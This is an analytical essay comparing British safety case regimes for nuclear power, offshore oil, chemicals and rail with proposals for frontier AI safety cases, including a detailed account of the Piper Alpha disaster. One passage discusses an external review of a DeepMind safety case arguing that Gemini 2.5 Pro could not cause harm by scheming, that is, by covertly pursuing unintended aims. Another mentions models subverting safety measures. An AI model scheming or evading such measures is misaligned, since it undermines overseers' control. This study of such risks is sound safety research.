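# Nuclear, Offshore and Rail Safety Case Regimes as Models for Frontier AI

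## What a safety case regime is

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely enough for one particular purpose and in one particular setting. British law requires companies that run nuclear power stations and offshore oil and gas platforms to produce one, and requires large chemical works to produce a close equivalent called a safety report. Railway companies also had to write safety cases until a different regime replaced that one. In each industry the company makes the argument and a state regulator tests it. Since 2024 researchers, companies and government bodies have proposed the same arrangement for frontier AI (general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence), citing nuclear power, offshore oil and rail as precedents.

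The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, adopts this definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to concern a given application in a given context. An operator therefore cannot show that a platform is safe in general, only argue that this platform, with this crew and this gas, is safe enough. A change in any of them can undo the argument.

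### The terms, on one platform

Suppose a North Sea platform has a compressor, which raises the pressure of natural gas so that it flows through a pipeline to shore. If a seal fails, gas escapes, and a spark may ignite it near where the crew work and sleep.

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling this risk. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, that is the operator of a platform that produces oil or gas, or the owner of any other installation, such as a drilling rig. One company is therefore responsible for the compressor, whoever built it.

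A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or procedure to use. For the compressor, it might require two gas detectors within a metre of each seal, tested every month. An inspector can check that with a tape measure and a logbook. Goal-setting law specifies the safety outcome and lets the duty holder choose how to achieve it. It might require the operator to prevent escaping gas from endangering anyone on board, so far as is reasonably practicable. The operator may then choose detectors, a better seal, or a compressor further from the living quarters, and has to defend the choice.

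Neither kind of law is new, and neither is plainly better. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), a former British safety case regulator, gives examples of both. A 1965 rule barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961, by contrast, required every dangerous part of machinery to be "securely fenced" without specifying which parts or how, a duty that dated back to the early 1900s. Many people credited the power press rules, backed by active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubted that anyone had isolated the cause.

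Permissioning is a legal requirement to obtain a regulator's licence, consent or acceptance before starting or continuing an activity. Without this requirement, an operator can start work and may be inspected only later. All oil and gas operations off Britain need an approved safety case, according to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, a guide to the law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, gives that approval, formally called acceptance, now jointly with a government minister. According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a circular for its own staff, acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and means that the document contains a reasoned case; it "does not mean that the installation is safe". Nuclear regulators add hold points, which the Office for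 Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes as stages beyond which a company may not proceed until ONR releases it.

Goal-setting and permissioning are separate choices, and a country can adopt either without the other. The fencing duty in the Factories Act set a goal but required no permission. The Explosives Act 1875 required a licence, and the licence fixed the layout of the factory. A safety case regime combines goal-setting with permissioning. The company chooses how to meet the goal, then has to persuade whoever grants permission before it may start.

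### The document and the regime

The safety case for the compressor is a set of documents. The safety case regime is the whole arrangement of law, regulator, inspection and sanctions within which companies write such documents and officials judge them. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian professor who studies industrial disasters, drew the distinction for an American audience. In 2010 the Macondo oil well had blown out in the Gulf of Mexico, and a presidential commission had recommended something like the North Sea's safety case approach. Little followed, partly because Americans widely misunderstood the idea. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, lists five features of a mature regime:

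- a systematic way of managing hazards
- an obligation on the company to argue its case before the regulator
- a regulator that is both competent and independent
- workforce involvement
- a general duty of care, which falls on the operator

Hazard management means that the operator identifies every major hazard, chooses controls, and plans how to keep them working. For the compressor, that covers the failing seal, the detectors, the valve that shuts off the gas, and the schedule for testing each of them. American law already required this of onshore chemical plants and refineries, and after Macondo it required a less detailed version offshore. Hopkins thought these rules supplied part of a safety case regime, but they did not require companies to argue their case to a regulator.

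The operator also has to show the regulator how it found the hazards, how it assessed the risks and why it chose one control over another. The regulator then accepts or rejects the case. American regulators made no such judgement before work began. Once the regulator has accepted the case, Wilkinson explains, the operator commits an offence by running the facility in any other way. An operator whose case promises monthly detector tests is in breach if it misses one. The phrase "goal-setting" tends to hide the fact that the regime still has detailed rules, written by the company. Governments can also keep some fixed rules of their own, such as which incidents a company must report.

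Hopkins gives the regulator the most emphasis, citing the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft's safety case, which the official review later called "a lamentable job from start to finish", had missed the hazards that caused the crash. No outside regulator had ever examined it; the people responsible had approved it among themselves at a "customer acceptance conference".

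Inspectors must audit against the safety case as well as read it. On the platform, they have to walk to the compressor and find out whether the detectors described in the safety case exist and work. This takes people who can talk as equals to a company's own risk managers, and Hopkins points out that such people cost far more than regulators usually pay. By contrast, James Watson, the director of the American offshore regulator at the time, said that the agency would do very few audits itself, so that companies would stay engaged in managing their own safety.

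Workforce involvement means that employees help develop the safety case and that inspectors consult employees' elected representatives during visits. Employees may know about problems that the engineers who wrote the case onshore may not, such as a compressor detector that the night shift silences because it gives false alarms. Unions often complain that companies and regulators implement these requirements poorly.

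The general duty of care obliges the operator to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. It lets the regulator act where no specific rule exists. For example, if better detectors are standard practice elsewhere, the regulator can reject worse ones. Hopkins shows what can happen without such a duty. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency proposed to fine BP $87 million for failing to make improvements at its Texas City refinery, the site of an earlier disaster. BP's lawyers argued in part that the industry standard for relief valves was only a recommended practice and so was not binding. Under a general duty that argument would have been irrelevant, because a court would have asked whether BP had done all that was reasonably practicable. Following the procedure is also no defence under the duty. An operator has still broken the law if its hazard study overlooked something that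 a reasonable operator would have found.

Hopkins argues that the five features depend on one another and that a working regime needs all of them. By this count, the United States had two. Hopkins is an advocate of safety case regimes and bases the list mainly on British and Australian offshore practice. Nimrod is good evidence that a safety case can fail when no independent person checks it, but Hopkins gives no comparable evidence that each of the other four features is indispensable.

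### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

The general duty of care entered British statute through a committee under Lord Robens, who had chaired the nationalised coal industry. The government appointed the committee in May 1970 as a planned review, not in response to a particular disaster. Around 1,000 people a year were dying at work and about half a million were being injured. The death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year at the start of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the yearly figures no longer showed a clear trend.

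The Robens Committee (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, concluded that Britain had too much safety law. There were nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them, and in England five government departments and seven inspectorates shared enforcement. Regulations still in force covered cutting files by hand and an abandoned method of making lead compounds. The committee's evidence suggested that more rules of this kind would do little good. Factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966 and traced only 50 of 270 reportable accidents to a clear breach of regulations. Most of the others involved working habits, untidy sites and human error.

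The committee named apathy as the most important single cause of accidents, and argued that a mass of official rules made it worse by teaching people that safety was the government's business. It wrote that primary responsibility belonged to "those who create the risks and those who work with them", and that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system".

This meant fewer detailed rules for ordinary workplaces, but the committee wanted tighter control of the most dangerous plants. It recommended licences for high-hazard installations such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, a specialised inspection unit for major hazards, and powers to require advance approval for new types of installation that handled dangerous substances. It wanted licensing kept to a few such cases, partly for fear that companies would otherwise come to see safety as the licensing authority's job. Safety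 case regimes draw on both parts of this advice. They leave the safety argument to the company that creates the risk, and require permission only where a failure could kill many people at once.

The report has had critics ever since, and *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015), a history of the report's ideas, collects their objections. Patrick Kinnersly called the supposed common interest of employers and workers in preventing accidents a dangerous myth. Robert Baldwin found the committee's view of rules and enforcement "almost a starry-eyed one". Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued that self-regulation collapses if one of the parties stops doing its part, for example when budget cuts keep the regulator from enforcing the law. This last objection applies directly to safety cases, because it implies that companies could keep writing them after regulators have stopped scrutinising them.

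Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act in July 1974. Section 2 obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act covered almost all workers, including some eight million who, by Sirrs's count, previously had no statutory protection. Detailed regulations sit beneath the general duties, and codes of practice and guidance cover much of what older regulations had covered. A new Health and Safety Commission took over policy in 1974, and HSE followed as its operating arm in 1975.

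The 1974 Act does not require a safety case. Ministers add that requirement for particular industries through regulations, such as the 2015 offshore regulations, which were made partly under the Act. The existing offshore rules came under the Act only in 1992, through the Offshore Safety Act, which also gave HSE power to enforce them in its own right (Barrell, 1992). Nuclear licences rest instead on the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which predates the Robens report, although the nuclear industry also applies the test of reasonable practicability that the 1974 Act made general.

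### When each industry acquired its regime

Accidents strongly influenced when the safety case regimes were introduced, although the Robens review may have been planned. The dates below come from Wilkinson, Barrell, and Sujan and colleagues.

| Industry | Accidents behind the regime | Law | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Windscale reactor fire, 1957 | Nuclear Installations Act (revised 1965) | 1959 |
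| Onshore chemicals | Flixborough explosion, 1974; Seveso chemical release, Italy, 1976 | Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (successor regulations 1999) | 1984 |
| Offshore oil and gas | Piper Alpha platform explosion, 1988 | Offshore Safety Act, then safety case regulations | 1992 |
| Rail | King's Cross station fire, 1987; Clapham rail crash, 1988 | Railways (Safety Case) Regulations | 1994 |

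The table makes the causes look simpler than they were. After an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people, HSE set up a panel of experts. In 1976 the panel proposed that operators identify their major hazards, control them and prepare to limit the damage. Britain planned to turn these proposals into regulations, but after the Seveso accident they became law through a European directive, which the British ideas had influenced. On the railways, privatisation mattered as much as the accidents. The government was splitting a single national operator into many companies and wanted a way to control safety across them.

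### Why people who work on AI look here

Several frontier AI developers already have a safety framework, a company's own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from all its frontier models. These risks include help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. A safety case would be narrower and more demanding, because the developer would have to argue that one system is safe enough for one particular use. In Hopkins's terms, a safety framework is closest to hazard management, and a company can write one without making a case to any regulator.

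The safety case regimes of older industries are attractive models for AI for three reasons. AI changes faster than officials can write detailed rules, a complaint the Robens Committee made about factory law. A developer knows its own model better than an outsider does, much as an offshore platform operator knows its own compressor. The accidents people fear most would be rare and very severe, so a good record so far is weak evidence of safety.

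It is harder to establish whether the older regimes delivered the benefits their admirers claim. Wilkinson credits safety cases with a better understanding of hazards and controls and better oversight by regulators, and reports that managers and most workers at hazardous sites thought them very successful. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sensible, without empirical evidence that it worked better than the alternatives. Anyone who wants to copy the model for AI therefore needs to know which of the claimed benefits the evidence supports, and how much they came from the written argument or from the inspectors and legal powers behind it.

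## How AI governance writers argue from the precedent

Most research on safety cases for frontier AI builds on two papers from 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sets out the arguments a developer could use to show that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, examines how companies and regulators might use such arguments when making decisions. Both introduce the idea with a brief reference to older industries. Clymer and colleagues call the safety case a method of presenting evidence "used in six industries in the UK", citing the review by Sujan and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues cite the same review among others, and name nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles.

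Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reconstructed the reasoning behind these references. All three work at the University of York, on safety assurance or law. They criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases, though they want AI developers to write them. In their version, slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. Industries where failure can kill people have used safety cases.
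2. Those industries offer useful techniques that can carry over to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

They attach a condition. If AI researchers do not carry over any of the relevant techniques, the second step no longer supports the conclusion.

The first step is true, but use is weak evidence of benefit. An industry can keep a method for decades because the law requires it. Even the review by Sujan and colleagues, which both 2024 papers cite, found that adoption had outpaced the evidence. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second step, and on what "useful" means there.

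### A way to reason, or a regime that works

Writers could cite the older industries to support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that setting out a structured argument helps people reason about whether a system is safe. A company can act on that claim alone, without a regulator. The strong claim is that safety case regimes demonstrably reduced accidents, so a similar regime would make AI safer. Supporting the strong claim requires accident records and evidence that the regime caused the improvement.

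Clymer and colleagues need only the weak claim. In their framework, the developer describes the AI system and its setting, lists outcomes that must not happen, and argues that each is unlikely. One such outcome is that the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leave the company's server. The argument can take four forms:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls such as monitoring prevent it from doing so.
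- The system could do serious harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues modelled their steps on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail. They also recommend some features of a regime, including auditors who keep investigating after approval and can revoke a certificate. They offer no evidence that such arrangements reduced accidents elsewhere. The merits of their four forms of argument do not depend on nuclear plants having used safety cases.

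*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a forum post that collects researchers' opinions, quotes a later email in which Clymer expected most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Working on them had drawn Clymer's attention to faults too rare to show up in testing but common enough to appear in use. Clymer also thought the nuclear precedent was a political handicap in the United States, because people associate it with hundreds of pages and slow review. Clymer suggested replacing "safety cases" with a term such as "risk assessments".

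Buhl and colleagues also discuss regulation. They expect an explicit argument to expose gaps in a developer's reasoning and show what follows when a safeguard stops working. Much of their support for these benefits comes from studies of the older industries, so they depend on the precedent more than Clymer and colleagues do. They concede that there is "little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases" and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce, but they point out that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective and that Britain recognises them as best practice. They also report the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance.

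Practitioners' approval is some evidence in favor of safety cases, although people who write or review them for a living have reasons to think well of them. It is better evidence that the work helps practitioners think than that it has reduced deaths. Buhl and colleagues accordingly recommend that governments "consider" safety cases for assessing compliance with future regulation, and warn that using them may be inadvisable if certain problems remain unsolved, including the shortage of people able to review them.

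The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier AI, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. In a statement describing the programme, AISI adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case but was wary of assuming that the older methods would carry over. It described frontier AI as more uncertain than the industries that already use safety cases, because the field lacks established theory and practice. Researchers disagreed, for instance, about whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert safety measures. AISI concluded that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, and planned to produce "sketches" of partial ones.

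AISI researchers were later more positive about safety cases. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe. In an AISI blog post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues call them a "widely used technique" but expect them to be most useful, for now, for decisions inside companies. This is the weak claim, because safety cases can improve a company's reasoning without giving anyone outside the power to stop it.

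The international reviews of the evidence are more reserved still. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described safety cases as an approach adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. It noted that few AI developers had adopted them and that experts disagreed about whether they suited general-purpose AI. In the next full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give safety cases one entry in a table of risk analysis methods. They make no claim there about accidents, and caution that some of the methods will not suit every developer.

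Companies have adopted safety cases but kept most of the judgement in-house. Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and gave a corporate governance body the power to approve it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches a capability level that Google considers critical, a safety case informs the assessment of the risk remaining after safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and describes judgement by third parties as probably the best arrangement. Anthropic does not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it does commit to publishing reports on the risks of its models and aims to have outsiders review them.

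None of these proponents rests the proposal on the strong claim, but readers can easily supply it, because a list that includes nuclear power and aviation brings to mind industries with good safety records. Feakins and colleagues come close to supplying it when they write that both 2024 papers rely on safety cases having been used "successfully". That word appears in neither of the passages they quote, nor in their own list of premises. Adding it turns the argument into one about results, for which the proponents have offered very little evidence.

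### Checking the retold history

Feakins and colleagues write that Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. That was the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, which consolidated earlier law. Parliament had already introduced licensing for commercial reactors in 1959. The 1965 Act does not use the term "safety case". It forbids companies to operate a reactor without a site licence, and provides for the regulator to attach conditions to the licence. One of those conditions requires safety cases. By contrast, the offshore regulations of 1992 and the railway regulations of 1994 have the term in their titles.

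Parliament first created a power to refuse permission, and the written safety case developed under that power. A history that begins with the safety case makes the power look like a later or optional addition.

Buhl and colleagues write that industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once relied on specific design rules, that accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, and that safety cases emerged as the alternative. This account fits offshore oil well, because the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster recommended moving from detailed rules to goals. It fits nuclear power, chemicals and rail less well. Parliament introduced nuclear licensing while Britain's first commercial nuclear power stations were still under construction, so there were no earlier rules for running them to replace. The Flixborough panel's proposals mostly filled a gap in regulation,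 and railway safety cases owed as much to privatisation as to accidents.

The British record gives little support to the idea that detailed rules fail in general. The Robens Committee complained about such rules in ordinary workplaces, and even there the power press rules had a good reputation. In nuclear power and chemicals, officials asked companies to argue their own case partly because adequate rules did not yet exist. Frontier AI is closer to that situation than to one in which rules have been tried and failed, which leaves open the possibility that rules will work once people know what to put in them. Buhl and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that regulators could turn proven practices into precise rules as the technology develops.

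AI governance writers' most specific legal claim is that in nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemicals, and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. The law differs among these four sectors.

| Industry | What British law requires | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | A site licence, followed by regulatory control of later stages through licence conditions | Broadly, but approval does not come all at once |
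| Offshore oil and gas | Acceptance of the safety case before an installation operates | Yes, though the decision is called acceptance |
| Onshore chemicals | A safety report, which officials examine | No, because officials neither license the site nor accept the report |
| Rail | Acceptance of a safety case, under regulations made in 2000 | Only until the government revoked those regulations in 2006 |

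The clearest error concerns onshore chemicals. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), the operator of a large site sends a safety report to the competent authority, which for most sites is HSE acting with an environmental regulator. Officials examine the report and send the operator their conclusions. The operator of a new site must wait for those conclusions before starting construction and again before starting operation, so the procedure works somewhat like a hold point. Officials must also prohibit operation if the measures for preventing major accidents are seriously deficient. An existing site, however, keeps operating while officials examine its revised report, and does not need their approval to continue.

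The chemicals regime, COMAH, matters to the AI debate because it sits between full permissioning and a proposal that Buhl and colleagues make separately. They suggest that governments could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases, with no power to block a release, and add powers later if the evidence of risk grows. Under COMAH, officials examine each site's safety argument and can shut down a seriously deficient site, but they do not approve each site. Buhl and colleagues describe all four industries as licensing regimes, and so pass over a precedent for the kind of gradual approach they recommend.

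The critics make a similar mistake. Feakins and colleagues cite the offshore regulations of 1992 as the current requirement on energy companies, although the government replaced them in 2005 and made new ones in 2015. These mistakes do not defeat the weak claim, since a structured argument can help people think whatever the law was in 1965 or 1992. They matter much more to anyone who wants to copy a regime, because the retold history makes the older regimes look more uniform than they were and gives the safety case more prominence than the various powers officials held over the companies writing it.

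### Taking the name and leaving the method

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI researchers have borrowed the term, the basic idea and the justification from safety engineering but departed from much of its method. If so, the researchers cannot cite the older industries' record as support, because they are proposing something different.

The most serious departure concerns timing. Engineers should begin a safety case when they begin designing a system, and maintain it until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues focus instead on the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. An AI developer could train a model, test it for dangerous abilities, find none, and present the result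 as a safety case. By then the argument can no longer influence the choice of training data, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

A second departure is that Clymer and colleagues start from catastrophes, such as those causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Safety engineers start by identifying what could cause harm, then argue that they have controlled it. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. They also find mistakes in the diagrams that show how a safety case fits together. In one AISI template, a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

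They worry that such documents will become what engineers call paper safety, a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. The forum post also quotes a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues accept that this describes bad safety cases. They propose collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so that the argument reports what developers did about each hazard.

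Some of Feakins and colleagues' other objections are less persuasive. They fault Clymer and colleagues for proposing that regulators turn parts of safety cases into hard standards, on the grounds that safety cases belong to flexible, goal-setting law, but working regimes mix the two. They also object to "risk cases" because the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected these as a replacement for safety cases, but Clymer and colleagues mean something else by the term. They want a risk case reviewed alongside the safety case, which in effect puts the AI system on trial and would provide the opposition that the Nimrod safety case never faced.

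AI researchers have answers to parts of the charge, and it fits some of their literature much better than the rest. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document, advise developers to build it gradually from the design stage, and want updates after events such as the discovery of a new way around a model's safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but consider it brief. AISI described its template as a "proof of concept" covering only some of the relevant arguments, and wrote that a full safety case would also deal with staff training and the company's safety culture. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an established engineering method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, though trying to do so could improve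 the safety case.

The best reply is that following safety case methods more faithfully would not supply the missing knowledge. Engineers on an oil platform can list the ways a compressor seal fails because they understand how the compressor works. Buhl and colleagues point out that even AI developers lack a comparable understanding of their models. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI. Their example safety case improves coverage by including development, deployment and monitoring after release, but its evidence comes from existing AI research. If that evidence is weak, arranging it properly will make the weakness easier to see but won't make the evidence stronger.

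It is still useful to be able to see the weakness, as an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case showed. The company had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked the necessary combination. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine this argument for about a day a week over three months.

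Many of the reviewers' findings support Feakins and colleagues. The safety case broke many of the rules of the notation the reviewers applied, left important terms undefined, and came with no published hazard analysis. It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm's ordinary controls had failed, though nobody had hidden anything. An AI system with similar access might do comparable damage even if it were not good at deception.

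The reviewers nonetheless called the safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing frontier models. They could find its faults because Google DeepMind had written the argument down and published it. This is good evidence, from one case, for the weak claim, but it gives little support to the strong claim. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research. They had limited contact with the company and no power to make it correct anything they found.

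## Piper Alpha and the move from rules to goals

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 110 miles off Aberdeen, and killed 167 people, more than any other offshore accident. Britain responded by introducing its offshore safety case regime. The events of that night only partly support the common claim that the disaster proves detailed rules do not work.

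### How the accident happened

Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. On the day of the accident, one pump was out of service for two jobs. Each job had its own permit to work, a form that authorises maintenance and should stop anyone from using the equipment until the work is done. One permit covered repairs to the pump, and the other covered testing of its relief valve, which lets out excess pressure. Technicians had removed the valve and closed the open pipe with a loosely fitted metal plate.

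According to CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American engineering body's summary of the official inquiry, the technicians had not finished when their shift ended. Their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the handover the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the valve. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

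Later in the shift the working pump stopped. The night crew needed a pump to keep production going and knew only about the pump repair, so they started the spare. Condensate leaked past the plate, which was hard to see from the pump, and formed a cloud that ignited. The inquiry judged this the most likely explanation. Vielvoye (1990), an oil industry journalist, reported when the findings came out that most of the equipment lay in wreckage on the seabed and key witnesses had died.

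The first explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. Operators had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual to protect divers in the water, and now nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Even if the pumps had started, the water might not have helped much, because in a test that May about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit part of the platform were blocked.

Other platforms connected to Piper Alpha by pipeline kept operating for another 30 to 60 minutes. Their managers expected word from Piper Alpha if they needed to stop, but the explosion had cut its communications. The pipelines fed the fire, and the heat broke the gas risers, the sections of pipeline that run up from the seabed to the platform. At its height, the fire burned gas as fast as the whole United Kingdom normally did. Many of the crew had gone to the living quarters, as they were trained to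 do, and 81 people died there from smoke while waiting for instructions. Of the 226 on board, 61 survived, most by climbing down ropes and hoses or jumping into the sea. Two rescuers also died.

### What Cullen blamed

The government appointed Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. He reported in November 1990, making 106 recommendations and severely criticising Occidental, the platform's operator. Its staff often broke the company's own permit procedure, leaving out signatures and gas test results and closing permits without inspecting the work. A worker had died in 1987 partly because of a permit failure, and Occidental pleaded guilty over the death but made no substantial improvement. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report had warned managers that a large gas fire could make the platform hard to evacuate, but they thought such a fire unlikely and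 trusted the existing protection.

The Department of Energy, which regulated offshore safety, had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had missed faults he considered easy to find. He put this down partly to poor guidance and too few staff, but also questioned whether such inspections could ever reveal how well a company managed safety.

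Cullen complained that many regulations imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, had fallen behind the technology, and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of safety in a wider sense. According to *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011), he also thought detailed rules were poorly suited to dangers that arise from the way components interact.

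### How much the rules explain

The offshore rules were themselves a response to too little law. When Britain first licensed offshore exploration in 1964, the minister told companies to follow the petroleum industry's own code of practice. The only penalty for ignoring it appears to have been the loss of the licence. In December 1965 BP's Sea Gem drilling rig sank and 13 people died, and the inquiry that followed asked for a statutory code with credible sanctions. Parliament passed an Act for this purpose in 1971, but officials did not finish the eleven sets of regulations under it until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, four years after Piper Alpha's oilfield began producing.

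These rules explain little about the leak. The permit system was Occidental's own, and it failed because people ignored it. A safety case regime also relies on procedures that a company writes and promises to follow, so goal-setting law alone would not have kept the pump switched off. The criticism of rules applies better to the spread of the fire. A platform's pipelines, fire pumps and living quarters can each meet the requirements without anyone asking what happens if a riser breaks and the crew cannot leave. If the law had required a formal assessment of such hazards, the engineers' warning might have reached someone outside the company.

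Offshore law already included goals in 1988. The general duty in the 1974 Act had applied offshore since 1977, alongside the detailed rules. The Department of Energy enforced both, an arrangement that Paterson calls untidy at best and incoherent at worst. Occidental therefore already had the kind of duty on which safety case regimes rest. But the department had continued to rely on narrow rules, and according to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, Cullen thought its approach had held back offshore safety by "many years".

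The department was also short of inspectors. After Cullen reported, the Labour MP Frank Dobson asked the energy secretary, John Wakeham, to confirm that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations at the time of the disaster. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, Wakeham did not dispute the figure but replied that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60. The figures of eight and 60 must refer to different dates or different kinds of staff.

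Critics had long objected that the same department issued production licences and policed safety. After a blowout in Norwegian waters in 1977, the government asked a committee under J. H. Burgoyne to review offshore safety. The majority advised leaving safety with the department, but the two trade union members dissented. They argued, as an MP recalled in Hansard (1980), that safety should not belong to the department that sponsored the industry, and they warned of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups". Ministers sided with the majority in 1980.

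Dobson later said that the committee's main recommendations included goal-setting law and that ministers had done virtually nothing about them. In Paterson's reading, however, the committee saw that the two sets of law clashed but did not recommend bringing offshore regulation into line with the approach on land. Ministers had acted on some of the report, since a written answer in Hansard (1981) lists nearly half of its 62 recommendations as implemented in whole or in part.

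It is harder to show that the department's double role did any harm. Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety. The evidence of poor inspection is stronger, because Cullen documented it on Piper Alpha itself. Poor management at Occidental best explains the leak, and weak inspection helps explain why nobody corrected the company's failings. Narrow rules probably made it easier for both Occidental and the inspectors to overlook the danger of a large gas fire. After 1990 Britain changed the law, the regulator and the regulator's budget together, so nobody can credit later improvements to goal-setting alone.

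### The 1992 regulations and the rules around them

Cullen proposed that the operator of each installation submit a safety case to HSE, which would take over from the Department of Energy. The government accepted all his recommendations. Wakeham told MPs that minutely detailed rules would be "self-defeating" because they would hinder new technology and better safety techniques (Hansard, 1991).

Ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992. They took effect in May 1993, and from the end of November 1995 no installation could lawfully operate without an accepted safety case. The duty holder had to show that it:

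- had a management system that would ensure compliance with safety law
- had adequate arrangements for auditing and reporting
- had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- had evaluated the risks and taken measures to reduce them to the lowest level reasonably practicable

The audit requirement addressed a failing on Piper Alpha, where managers had assumed that the permit system worked because nobody reported problems with it. Duty holders also had to keep the safety case up to date, resubmit it every three years, and obtain HSE's acceptance again before making a material change. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the first head of HSE's offshore division, explains that the offshore regime went beyond the law for chemical works at the time because offshore companies had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, while chemical companies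 only had to supply certain information.

Some detailed rules remained. Almost immediately after the disaster, without waiting for Cullen, the government had ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on their pipelines or move existing ones closer to the waterline. Cullen also wanted some fixed requirements, such as lifeboats with room for 150% of the crew and smokehoods that protect the wearer for at least ten minutes. But he called for no immediate requirement to fit valves on pipelines at the seabed, and left operators to show that they had dealt with the hazard. The difference makes sense because anyone escaping through smoke needs a hood, whatever the platform's design, while the value of a seabed valve depends on the pipeline.

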